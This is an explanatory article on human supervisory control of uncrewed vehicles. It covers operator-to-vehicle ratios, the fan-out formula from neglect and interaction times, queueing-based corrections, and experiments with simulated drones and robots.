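# How many uncrewed vehicles one person can supervise

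## What supervising many vehicles at once involves

An uncrewed vehicle is a drone, car, boat or ground robot with nobody on board. Nearly all of them still involve people. Introducing a NATO group's work on such vehicles, Reising and Taylor wrote that no truly uninhabited military system exists, because an operator always stays involved in some way. The number of operators a fleet needs affects a delivery company's costs, an army's manpower and everyone's safety. Staffing is usually expressed as an operator-to-vehicle ratio, so 1:20 means one person supervising twenty vehicles. A person's span of control is the largest number of vehicles they can supervise while performance stays acceptable.

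Published figures for how many vehicles one person can supervise differ by a factor of twenty or more. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared simulator studies and found that several converged on four or five vehicles per person. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, concluded that one person can, after exercises with real drones and ground robots at a US Army training site. Better software accounts for some of the gap, but the work also differed. People in the simulators mostly dealt with vehicles one at a time, while the commander in the field mostly gave tasks to groups of vehicles and could let the software choose which ones went.

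### Three kinds of control

Take a single job, photographing the four walls and the roof of a building from the air.

An operator who steers a drone with a pair of control sticks has to correct for the wind, keep a safe distance from the wall, work out where to go next, point the camera and judge whether the pictures are good enough. Cummings and colleagues describe this work as three nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft stable, the middle one gets it from place to place, and the outermost covers the mission, meaning what to look at and what to do about it. If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too, so the operator has to attend to flying first and can give the mission only the attention that remains. Cummings and colleagues cite numerous crashes of the Predator, a large US military drone, as examples of what happens when operators get those priorities wrong. Cummings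 and Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, conclude that people who fly by hand will necessarily handle fewer vehicles. None of the studies in the 2007 comparison tested flying several aircraft by hand, because all of them used an autopilot for the innermost loop.

Once the drones fly themselves, the same operator can supervise several, directing each one separately. They might send one drone along the north wall and another along the east wall, draw a route for each, watch their progress and step in when something goes wrong. In this arrangement, called supervisory control, the person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while the machine steers. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, divides the job into five roles that usually follow in order: planning,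 instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result for next time. Each additional drone has its own route and battery to monitor and its own possible faults, so the work grows with the number of vehicles. How steeply it grows depends on what the software takes over. In the studies that Cummings and colleagues compared, a person who still handled both navigation and camera managed one aircraft, and a person with an autopilot that followed routes managed two. A person redirecting cruise missiles that flew and navigated themselves managed up to twelve.

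With group tasking, the operator points at a building and orders a survey. Giving the order takes about the same effort for three drones as for thirty. In the system that Adams and colleagues tested, software then sends nearby drones with the right cameras, facing forward for the walls and down for the roof. A drone with a low battery can request its own replacement. A predefined group task like this is called a play, a term from American football. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback, who picks a play and then adjusts it to the weather and the defence.

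Group tasking can let one person supervise a hundred vehicles, but the workload still depends partly on the number of vehicles, because drones break down, lose radio contact and get stuck. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that operators often still need access to single vehicles to diagnose faults. One person can therefore supervise a large group only while little of this individual attention is needed.

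### What fills up the operator

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the remainder. Suppose each drone needs two minutes of a person's attention four times an hour. Six drones then take 48 minutes of every hour, so the operator's utilisation, the share of working time in which they are busy with a task, is 80 per cent. Eight drones would take 64 minutes, which is more than one person can give in an hour. Now suppose an operator spends 15 minutes an hour giving group tasks to a hundred drones, and each drone needs individual help only once in ten hours. Ten problems an hour at two minutes each bring the total to 35 minutes, a comfortable utilisation of 58 per cent. If the wind picks up and each drone needs help once every two hours instead, the problems alone take 100 minutes an hour, and one person can no longer supervise all hundred drones.

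Utilisation measures only time. Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's mental and physical capacity, and forty busy minutes can be easy or exhausting. Adams and colleagues split workload into five parts: cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical. The split is useful because two visual tasks interfere with each other more than a visual task and an auditory one. Performance tends to fall when workload is very high, because the operator cannot keep up, and when it is very low, because the operator stops paying attention. Low workload is a real danger in this job, which consists largely of watching vehicles that don't need help.

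The operator also has to know what is going on. The standard account of situation awareness, which Chen and colleagues take from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. In the building survey, perception means seeing that the battery of the drone on the north wall is at 20 per cent, comprehension means realising that the drone cannot finish the wall and still get home, and projection means foreseeing that in four minutes no drone will be covering that side. A display that lists a hundred battery levels helps with perception but may not help with the other two, so an operator with every fact on the screen may still act too late.

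All this rests on a theory of attention that the psychologists A. T. Welford and Donald Broadbent developed in the 1950s. Single-channel theory, as Cummings and colleagues cite it, holds that people cannot perform high-speed tasks at the same time. People can listen while they look, but when two problems both call for a decision, they have to settle one before they can think properly about the other.

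Problems that arrive together form a queue. If three drones need help at the same moment and each takes 40 seconds, one gets help at once, another waits 40 seconds and the last waits 80, for two minutes of waiting in total. With six drones, the last waits three minutes and 20 seconds and the total is ten minutes, five times as much waiting for twice as many problems. Yet those six problems amount to only four minutes of work, so if nothing else happens in that hour, the operator's utilisation is under 7 per cent. That average can look safe even though some vehicles waited too long for help. Engineers therefore model the job as a flow of tasks through a system instead of simply counting vehicles. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes this approach.

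### From generals to drone crews

People worried about how many subordinates one person can handle long before drones existed. Histories of management usually credit the British general Sir Ian Hamilton with bringing the question to public notice. In 1921 he wrote that the average human brain works best when handling "from three to six other brains", with three nearer the top of an organisation and six nearer the bottom.

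The management writer V. A. Graicunas tried to give the rule a mathematical basis. Graicunas, in *Relationship in Organization* (1937), argued that a supervisor has to keep track of relationships as well as people. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, Tom deals with each of them alone, with each in the presence of the other, and with what each thinks of the other, which makes six relationships. For *n* subordinates the fullest count is

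*n* × (2ⁿ⁻¹ + *n* − 1).

Graicunas calculated that a supervisor and four subordinates have 44 relationships among them, rising to 100 with five subordinates and 24,708 with twelve. He concluded that a supervisor should have at most five subordinates, and probably only four.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is shaky. The formula gives every relationship the same weight, and Graicunas chose the fullest count because there was no way to assign comparable weights to the different kinds. The formula doesn't show that a manager attends to all 44 relationships. Graicunas's exception, that a supervisor can handle more people when their work is unconnected, has held up better than the rule. For example, a British divisional commander in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another.

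The same exception applies to vehicles. Ten drones delivering parcels to distant addresses are ten separate problems, but ten drones circling one building also form 45 pairs that could collide, and a person or program has to keep each pair apart. ASSURE (2021), a university research alliance that works for the US aviation regulator, made this distinction in a project on one person supervising several drones, with separate experiments for loosely coupled and tightly coupled tasks.

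By the 1990s, US Army researchers had given up on a fixed span of command. Ford, Mullen and Christ (1998), in *Effective Span of Command and Control by Echelon*, wrote that the "rule of five" rested on outmoded ideas about how people process information, and that standard procedures, similar tasks and clear lines of communication could overcome much of the limit. They interviewed 55 officers about seven factors that might affect a commander's span: the task, the organisation's structure, the complexity of the surroundings, how long the unit had worked together, technology, the individuals, and outside organisations. The number of subordinate units was only one element of one factor. The study relies on officers' recollections and ratings, so it shows which factors commanders found useful for explaining their difficulties, but not how much each one contributes to them.

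Uncrewed aircraft at first needed more than one person per vehicle, even though the armed forces were trying to cut staff. The Predator and the smaller Shadow each needed a crew of two. *Teams*, a survey chapter on human-robot interaction, describes the usual division of labour as a pilot, who handles navigation and control, and a second person, who runs the cameras and other sensors. Search-and-rescue robots also typically had crews of two or more.

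In the 2000s the Pentagon set out to reverse the ratio of people to uncrewed aircraft. Its 2005 roadmap called for research into the conditions under which a single pilot could control several aircraft at once. In 2009 General Norton Schwartz, then the Air Force's chief of staff, said that the service's program should move toward multi-aircraft control, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan*. These plans came well before the evidence: when Cummings and colleagues compared the existing studies in 2007, in response to the roadmap, they found that all of them had taken place in simulators. They also doubted that the studies could be meaningfully compared, since each defined "control" differently and the amount of automation varied.

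### What a usable ratio must specify

Hunt and colleagues call it impractical to define a universal number of robots that one person can manage, because the number varies so widely with the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour. A ratio such as 1:20 is therefore of little use to an operator or a regulator unless it comes with five further facts.

How many vehicles one person can supervise depends partly on the task, including whether the vehicles' jobs depend on one another. It also depends on the level of autonomy, meaning which of the three loops the software runs and what it hands back to the person. Crandall and Cummings (2007) also ask when that level should change during a mission, since a fleet that runs itself in good weather but needs help in bad weather has, in effect, two ratios of vehicles to people.

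A ratio also needs a standard of acceptable performance, and the older research is weak on this point. In most of the studies in the 2007 comparison, an expert judged whether the operator was coping. Cummings and colleagues preferred to measure performance, and described a model that added up fuel, missed targets and delays. In that model, the best number of combat drones per person was between two and four, and performance declined markedly beyond about five. The model could therefore support a ratio of three or five, depending on whether the standard is the best result or a tolerable one.

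Conditions include the weather, the quality of the radio links, the pace of events and what the operator was doing a moment earlier. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people short clips of moving drones, asked them which colour of drone had vanished and had them rate their workload. After a small cut in the number of drones, people tended to rate their workload at least as high as they did when the number had been at that lower level all along. After larger changes, the difference disappeared. The task was only watching, which software can largely take over in practice, so the experiment is of little use for deciding how large a fleet should be. But it does suggest that the same person can find the same number of vehicles more or less demanding from one minute to the next.

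Support staff are the detail most often left out. In the field exercise with the large swarm, one commander gave the orders while other people swapped the drones' batteries. *Teams* reports a proposal to ask instead how many people it takes to run a fixed number of robots efficiently, allowing for handoffs between them. By that measure, one supervisor with twenty drones and two colleagues changing batteries is a crew of three for twenty vehicles. An employer who budgets for only one person will be two people short, though the arrangement may still be good value.

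## Estimating an upper limit from how long vehicles can be left alone

Fan-out, the simplest estimate of how many vehicles one person could run, is based on two measurements. Neglect time is how long an operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up. Olsen and Goodrich (2003) proposed the measure in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, and researchers still use it. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, cites a version of it as the way to estimate how many drones one person can control.

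### From two times to one number

Take a drone that an operator can leave alone for 10 minutes and that then needs 30 seconds of help. While it works alone, the operator has 600 seconds for other drones. At 30 seconds each, that is enough to help 20 of them before the first one needs attention again. Counting the first drone as well, the operator can run 21. With NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time, fan-out is

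FO = NT/IT + 1 = 600/30 + 1 = 21.

Olsen and Goodrich reach the same limit by calculating the share of the operator's time that each drone takes up, which they call robot attention demand. Each drone needs the operator's attention for 30 seconds of every 630-second cycle, so its share is IT/(IT + NT), or 4.8 per cent. Dividing one by this share gives 21 drones. An ordinary car's share is close to 100 per cent because a driver can hardly neglect it at all, so one person can drive only one car.

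Twenty-one drones is an upper limit because helping each one for 30 seconds fills the whole 630-second cycle. The operator's utilisation is then 100 per cent, and every drone gets help on time only if each needs it just as the operator finishes with the one before. If one job overruns by a minute, the drones next in line have to wait.

Either halving the help time to 15 seconds or doubling the neglect time to 20 minutes would raise the fan-out to 41. In practice, the two times are hard to change separately. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run for longer on its own, but the operator could spend so long writing the instructions that the gain disappears. An easy way to raise neglect time is to slow the robot down so that it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. This helps if the robot's job is to study the trees along the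 way, but not if it just needs to reach a destination.

### Measuring the times

A neglect time is hard to interpret without knowing the standard used to set it. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) define it as the expected time before performance drops below a chosen threshold. If the drone's 10 minutes is an average, some drones will need help much sooner. Crandall and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, which is to choose a time over which the operator can be 90 per cent confident that the robot won't fail. If that time were five minutes for the drone, the fan-out would be 11.

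In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) tried to measure neglect time by placing simulated robots at random, giving them random goals and timing them until they stopped making progress. This gave much longer times than they saw in actual use. Videotapes of the sessions suggested that people redirected robots heading for dead ends before they got stuck, and often set goals only a short distance away because they didn't trust the robots to get round small obstacles. The researchers also had no good measure of how much of a robot's working time overlapped with the time the operator spent on it.

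Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time (AT), which runs from one command until the robot either stops making progress or receives another command. It differs from neglect time because an operator may watch a robot that is working perfectly well, for instance to make sure that it doesn't overshoot. The robot is active, but the operator isn't free to do anything else. They link the two with

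AT = O × IT + NT,

where O is the fraction of the interaction time during which the robot keeps working, and they define fan-out as AT/IT. Substituting the first equation into the second gives FO = NT/IT + O. If the drone in the example goes on working while the operator helps it, O is 1 and the fan-out is 21, as before. If it has to stop, O is 0 and the fan-out is 20: the operator still has 21 drones in rotation, but one of them is always standing still. The two formulas therefore never differ by more than one vehicle when the same times go into them. The choice of times makes a much bigger difference.

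Interaction time is harder to measure, because the operator spends most of it thinking. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, understanding that robot's situation, working out what it should do, and giving the command, which is usually a small part. They thought that understanding the situation probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots become.

Since nobody can time those steps directly, Olsen and Wood estimated the effort involved from the number of robots people kept active. They gave each person more robots than that person could use, counted the active ones at regular intervals, and took the average as the fan-out. They then divided activity time by the fan-out to get a figure they call interaction effort, which they use to compare interfaces and don't treat as a true time in seconds.

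The time a robot can be left alone in a simulator may not hold in the field. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students steer simulated robots through mazes and forced them to look away for set periods. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots following a list of waypoints still performed at about 40 per cent of capacity, while robots that took one instruction per junction were at or near zero. The researchers then repeated the comparison in a condemned building with a real robot and eight people who had driven it before. The waypoint method still held up better under neglect, but the junction method now performed better while someone was attending to the robot. The real robot's estimate of its own position was imprecise, so it sometimes put the waypoints in the wrong place.

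### What the maze races found

Olsen and Wood tested their formula on a search task with three kinds of simulated robot. The simple robot drove straight at its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The second kind bounced off obstacles and kept trying to get closer to its goal, and the third planned a path around everything within its sensor range. Some early participants collected their payment without really trying, which lowered the fan-out, so the researchers turned the trials into races with cash prizes. In each race, eight people competed on identical mazes, each with 18 robots and ten targets to find.

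| Robot | Obstacle density | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bouncing | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

All three robots had the same controls, so if the formula was right, interaction effort should have been the same for each. Olsen and Wood found no statistically significant difference at either density and took this as support for the formula.

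This is weaker support than it looks, because the average number of active robots has to equal the rate at which people give commands multiplied by how long each command keeps a robot going. Dividing activity time by fan-out therefore gives the average time between commands, whatever the operator was doing in that time. In the races, people gave commands at about the same pace for clever robots as for simple ones, so longer activity times did lead to more working robots. But the pace of commands isn't a separate measurement of how long it takes to help a robot.

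The planning robot's fan-out was nearly 80 per cent higher in the clearer maze, with the same software and controls. A vendor who measures fan-out over open fields and quotes it for a town could be wrong by at least as much.

Two further races gave results that did not fully fit the formula. In one, the researchers lowered the screen resolution so that people had to scroll around the maze. Interaction effort rose by 25 per cent for the bouncing robots and 46 per cent for the simple ones, although the formula implies that a worse interface should raise it equally for every robot. In the other, the researchers varied the robots' speed. With slow bouncing robots, people kept 4.44 going at once and the interaction effort was 3.51. With the fastest, the figures were 1.62 and 2.53. Each robot apparently takes more effort when there are more of them, presumably because the operator has more to monitor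 and more situations to remember.

### Fleets with different vehicles

Few real fleets consist of identical vehicles. The estimate can be extended to mixed fleets by adding up each vehicle's share of the operator's attention, IT/(IT + NT). If the total is more than one, no single operator can run the fleet.

Suppose an operator has twelve of the drones from the example and two ground robots, each of which can go two minutes alone and then needs 30 seconds of help. The drones together take 57 per cent of the operator's time and the ground robots take 20 per cent each, for a total of 97 per cent. A thirteenth drone would raise the total to 102 per cent.

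Crandall and colleagues define the shares in the same way but describe a stricter test for mixed teams, in which each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to help all the others. The fleet above fails this test because the operator needs six and a half minutes to help the other thirteen vehicles, and a ground robot can wait only two. The operator still has just enough time to run the fleet if they return to the ground robots more often than to the drones. Every 150 seconds they help both ground robots and three drones, so they reach all twelve drones in ten minutes.

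Adding up shares can mislead in the other direction. An operator might supervise a single drone and a robot that can go only ten seconds alone before it needs two seconds of help. Together they take just 21 per cent of the operator's time. But each time the operator spends 30 seconds on the drone, the robot is left alone for three times as long as it can manage. Anyone using the total should also compare the longest interaction time in the fleet with the shortest neglect time.

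Crandall and colleagues tested whether measurements from individual robots could predict how a team would perform. They measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people for two ways of directing a simulated robot, one junction at a time or by naming a region to explore. From these times they predicted how quickly one person with three robots would collect nine goals, for every mix of the two methods, and then had 24 other people do the task. The predictions were close in simple mazes and ranked the mixes in almost the right order. In complex mazes where most or all of the robots needed directions at every junction, people finished much faster than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so they stationed the robots in different areas and ignored the ones with no goal nearby.

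### Which way the assumptions push the estimate

Lecture slides by Sycara (2016) describe fan-out as an upper bound with many practical limits. Most, but not all, of its assumptions make the estimate too high.

The formula assumes that the operator switches between vehicles instantly. If the 30 seconds of help doesn't include the time it takes to recall what a drone was doing, the estimate is too high. Ten extra seconds per visit would lower the fan-out from 21 to 16.

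It also assumes that the operator notices every vehicle that needs help and never attends to one that doesn't. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the underlying model ignores false alarms. False alarms use up the operator's attention, so leaving them out raises the estimate. Missing a vehicle that needs help may take none of the operator's time, but the vehicle does no useful work until someone notices.

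A third assumption is that the times are stable, and the resulting error can go either way. If strong wind cuts the neglect time to five minutes, the fan-out falls to 11. An operator whose days are half calm and half windy has an average neglect time of seven and a half minutes, which gives a fan-out of 16, too low for calm days and far too high for windy ones. Ignoring fleet size also makes the estimate too high. In Olsen and Wood's speed test, interaction effort rose by 39 per cent between the smallest and largest numbers of bouncing robots. If the drone's 30 seconds came from a trial with one or two drones and grew by as much in a large fleet, the fan-out would be 15.

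*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots with occasional human help, applies the same arithmetic to measurements from a single robot. On the task that was easiest to supervise, the robot ran for 2,472 seconds and needed 21 seconds of help. Ten such robots would take up 8.5 per cent of one operator's time, and ten on the most demanding task would take up 30.8 per cent. Extending those shares to a fully occupied operator gives 32 to 117 robots, though the paper itself stops at ten. Calls for help bunch together even when the averages hold, and the paper notes that such averages put no limit on how many robots call at once or how long they wait.

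The assumption that vehicles are independent most needs checking case by case. The formula leaves out the work of keeping vehicles out of each other's way, so if the operator has to do that work, as might happen with drones circling one building, the estimate is too high. But vehicles that can stand in for one another may be easier to run than the formula implies, as the people who ignored their idle robots found. The task can also limit the number of useful vehicles before the operator's attention does. Olsen and Wood at first started all their robots in one corner of the maze, where the robots got in each other's way, and the measured fan-out was low even though the operators had attention to spare.

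The assumption that neglect makes performance worse can also fail. Sycara reports that delaying a command to a robot swarm sometimes improves the swarm's performance, an effect called neglect benevolence. Such a swarm has no sensible neglect time to use in the formula.

### What the operator believes about the vehicles

Olsen and Goodrich noticed that people who distrust a robot step in sooner, and they wrote that the effect needed more study. A neglect time measured in use therefore depends on both the robot and the person. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices stepped in early, while intermediate and expert operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. Expertise had a statistically significant effect on where people intervened, but a smaller one than the robot's situation.

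*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) divides neglect time into how long the robot can manage alone and how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound, called potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below that bound as the person's estimate becomes less accurate. In the paper's validation study, the two most common earlier models both predicted more robots than people actually kept going, and the new model came closer.

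*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a simulated escape room built to study the two times separately. A player sends robots across a map to collect keys and open locks, and on each visit estimates how long that robot will work alone. The simulation can calculate the actual time from the robot's speed and the distance it must travel. Players can't watch the robots continuously, so they rely on projected paths and on countdown timers set by their own estimates. Every second, the program records how many robots are active.

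The new model has held up in further tests by the same group. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed its advantage in a second setting with more uncertainty. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reports that it predicted fan-out significantly better than the older models across three experiments, and concludes that scale depends on how well the operator's attention matches what the robots can do, not on autonomy alone. The model will be harder to apply outdoors. Robots in the first version of the escape room travel in straight lines without obstacles, so their true neglect time is easy to calculate, but nobody knows in advance exactly how long a real drone can be left alone in gusting wind.

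An operator who underestimates how long a drone can be left alone can run fewer of them. Suppose the drone in the example can still manage ten minutes alone, but the operator trusts it for only four. If they come back every four minutes and spend the usual 30 seconds, they can run 240/30 + 1 = 9 drones instead of 21. Quick glances reduce the number less. With two ten-second looks during each ten-minute stretch, each drone takes 50 seconds of attention in every 630, so the operator can run twelve.

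If the operator believes that each drone can manage 15 minutes alone when it can manage only ten, the formula gives 31 drones, and one round of helping them all takes fifteen and a half minutes. Each drone works for ten minutes, waits for five and then gets its 30 seconds of help. At any moment about 20 are working, ten are waiting and one is with the operator, so the ten extra drones don't increase the number working.

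Keeping the fleet at 21 doesn't solve the problem if the operator still returns to each drone only after 15 minutes. On average, 13 or 14 drones are then working and nearly seven are waiting for help. The operator is busy only 68 per cent of the time, so a manager who looked only at utilisation might well assign them more drones.

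## Correcting the limit for queues, attention switching and unnoticed problems

The fan-out of 21 drones assumes that each drone gets help the moment it needs it, but operators are often busy with another drone or haven't noticed the problem. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell therefore added wait time to the fan-out formula. Wait time is how long a vehicle that needs help goes without it. They then measured the delays in an experiment with simulated strike drones.

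### Three delays and a revised formula

Suppose a drone photographing a building stops in front of a crane. The operator can take seconds or minutes to notice. If the operator is then busy rerouting another drone, this one waits in a queue. When its turn comes, it keeps hovering until the operator has dealt with the problem.

The delay during the interaction is already part of interaction time. The revised formula therefore adds only the delays from queues and unnoticed problems, which together make up WT:

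FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

If the drone in the earlier example also waits for one minute in every cycle, the formula gives 600/(30 + 60) + 1 = 7.7, so the limit falls from 21 drones to seven.

The formula counts a minute of waiting as a minute of the operator's work. That is reasonable for an unnoticed problem if the operator is idle. It is harder to justify for a queue, because the operator is then helping another drone, and the formula already counts that time as the other drone's interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more cautious upper limit, not as an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

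Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested both formulas on 12 people who sent simulated robots into a maze to fetch objects. People did best with four to six robots. The original formula gave higher limits in trials with more robots, because people with two robots kept correcting the robots' routes, while people with eight tended to leave each robot alone until it arrived. Adding wait times made the limits fairly consistent, but they were below four to six, perhaps partly because queues were counted twice.

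### The experiment with four strike drones

Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine were serving officers or officer cadets and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones on real missions. The drones followed planned routes by themselves. The operators had to reroute them around new threats, keep them on schedule and answer questions from a simulated commander.

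After up to two hours of training, each person completed two half-hour sessions, which ran about four times faster than real time. One session had seven unexpected events and the other had 13, some of them in clusters of two or three within a minute.

The researchers also compared four levels of decision support, with three people assigned to each. The manual version listed the schedule in a table, and the passive version showed it as a coloured timeline. The active version added warnings of upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to avoid them. Operators armed and fired the weapons by hand in these three versions, but in the super-active version the software did both unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

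| Delay | What the researchers timed | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | From selecting a drone with a problem to sending it a solution | 81.5 s | 57.6 s |
| Queue | Waiting while the operator finished with another drone and then came straight over | 35.0 s | 43.4 s |
| Unnoticed problem | A drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing | 263.7 s | 239.7 s |

Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of the delay in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. Typically, the operator forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it. More decision support shortened the interactions but had no statistically significant overall effect on the time lost to unnoticed problems.

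Cummings and Mitchell put the times from the busier session into both formulas. Accounting for waiting lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the decision support. The fall was 36 per cent even with the super-active version, in which the machine acted unless the person vetoed it. People using that version still had to reroute the drones themselves and overlooked some problems.

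These percentages are rough. With three people at each level of support, one unusually slow or inattentive person could shift a result considerably, and Cummings and Mitchell warn that the small sample limits how far the results generalise. Everyone supervised four drones, so the fall in capacity was calculated from the formula, not measured by adding drones until people failed. The paper doesn't specify whether the mean delays are for single events or whole sessions, which makes them risky to reuse in another calculation.

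The figure for unnoticed problems may also be too high, because the researchers inferred inattention from a lack of activity in the computer's records. An operator who had seen a problem and was still thinking about it could count as not having noticed. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, an earlier report on the same experiment, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) concluded that the need to keep track of events would put a clear upper limit on the number of vehicles per person. That seems plausible, but the experiment can't establish where the limit is, because it tested twelve people with four drones each.

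### Why performance can collapse

A small increase in the size of a fleet can cause a large increase in waiting. In the earlier example, each drone calls for help once every ten and a half minutes, so a fleet of N drones makes N/10.5 calls a minute. At half a minute per call, the operator's utilisation is N/21. Suppose that calls arrive at random and that the time each one takes also varies at random around the average. The standard result for a queue with one server is then

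average wait = help time × utilisation/(1 − utilisation) = 0.5N/(21 − N) minutes.

A drone in a fleet of ten waits an average of 27 seconds for the operator. The average wait rises to 75 seconds with 15 drones and ten minutes with 20. Going from 15 drones to 20 makes the fleet a third larger but the wait eight times as long, because a queue shrinks only when the operator has spare time. The operator has 29 per cent of their time spare with 15 drones and less than 5 per cent with 20.

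This simple queue overstates the waits in a small fleet of fixed size, because it assumes that new calls keep arriving at the same rate however many drones are already waiting. A drone that is already waiting can't call again, so if six drones in a fleet of 20 are waiting or getting help, only 14 can develop new problems. The table shows how much difference this makes when the other assumptions stay the same.

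| Drones | Average wait, simple queue | Average wait, closed fleet | Drones working at once, closed fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 s | 19 s | 9.2 |
| 15 | 75 s | 42 s | 13.4 |
| 20 | 10 min | 83 s | 16.8 |
| 30 | grows without limit | 4 min 38 s | 19.8 |

Waits depend on fleet size, so a wait measured in one fleet can't simply go into the formula for a fleet of a different size. In the simple queue, the one-minute wait that cut the estimate to seven drones would occur in a fleet of 14, while drones in a fleet of seven would wait only 15 seconds. Anyone using the revised formula should measure waits at roughly the fleet size they intend to run and count problems the operator hasn't noticed, which the queue calculation leaves out.

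In the closed fleet, the number of working drones levels off as the fleet grows, but it never falls. Going from 20 drones to 30 adds only three working drones and more than triples the wait. Performance collapses only if waiting creates more work or makes the operator slower, and in practice it can do both. A drone that waits too long may miss its target or fly into danger, and then it needs a new plan instead of a quick correction. Some work, such as messages and new orders, comes from outside the fleet and keeps arriving however many drones are waiting, so the simple queue better describes that part of the job.

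Busy operators also become less efficient. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found in *Modeling Workload Impact* that when an operator's utilisation was high, vehicles waited longer because the operator allocated attention poorly. In a large fleet, a small slowdown can make waits much longer. If a busy operator takes 36 seconds over each call instead of 30, the average wait in the closed fleet of 15 rises from 42 seconds to 69. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once utilisation passed 70 per cent. Keeping utilisation within that level would limit the fleet to 14 drones in the simple version of the example.

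In a companion paper on the four-drone experiment, *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell describe operators who became overloaded, which happened only in the busier session. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to keep up with all four, missed six targets and sent a drone through a threat area. This operator also left a drone circling for nearly five minutes before realising that it had stopped following the plan. The operator eventually sent two drones home, but by then the mission was badly compromised.

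The active software made overload worse. It highlighted possible busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead, and operators under pressure treated distant, uncertain ones as seriously as imminent ones. They repeatedly asked for later deadlines to smooth out the schedule. Delaying one target could change the drone's arrival times at all the later ones, so these requests added to the operators' workload. In the busier session, operators using this software scored significantly lower than those using any of the other three versions, including the plain table.

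### What it costs to switch between vehicles

An operator who switches from one drone to another first has to work out where the new one is, which way it is facing and what it was doing. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation. They couldn't measure it separately because they recorded when an operator selected a drone but not when the operator understood its situation.

Lewis, Chien and colleagues came closer in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, in which 30 people supervised six simulated robots searching an office building for disaster victims. When operators saw a victim in one robot's video, they had to select that robot, find it on the map, work out where its camera was pointing and mark the victim's position. From selecting the robot to marking the victim took 15 to 18 seconds on average, depending on the display. This includes the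 marking itself, and sometimes driving the robot to get a better view, so reorientation alone must have taken less.

Larger fleets don't necessarily make each switch slower. In the maze study, Crandall and Cummings found that the average interaction was about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. But as the team grew, people less often chose the robot estimated to be the best one to attend to. A person can therefore handle each robot quickly and still leave the most urgent one waiting.

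Interruptions cause delays that these measurements mostly leave out. When an operator stops drawing a route for one drone to answer another's alarm, they later have to remember what they were planning and check whether it still makes sense, because the first drone has moved in the meantime. This delays the first drone, so timing only the response to the alarm would underestimate the effect of the interruption.

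An operator attending to one vehicle can also miss changes elsewhere. In a second experiment by Lewis and colleagues, with eight robots, people failed to mark 11 to 15 victims who had appeared in a robot's camera view per session. Some of these victims may have been on screen while the operator was freeing a stuck robot.

### Letting the system choose the next vehicle

If people are slow to notice problems and often choose the wrong vehicle, letting the computer choose should help, according to queueing theory. Suppose one drone needs 90 seconds of help and two others need 15 seconds each. If the operator starts with the long job, the other two drones wait 90 and 105 seconds, or 195 in total. If the operator does the short jobs first, the waits are 15 and 30 seconds, or 45 in total.

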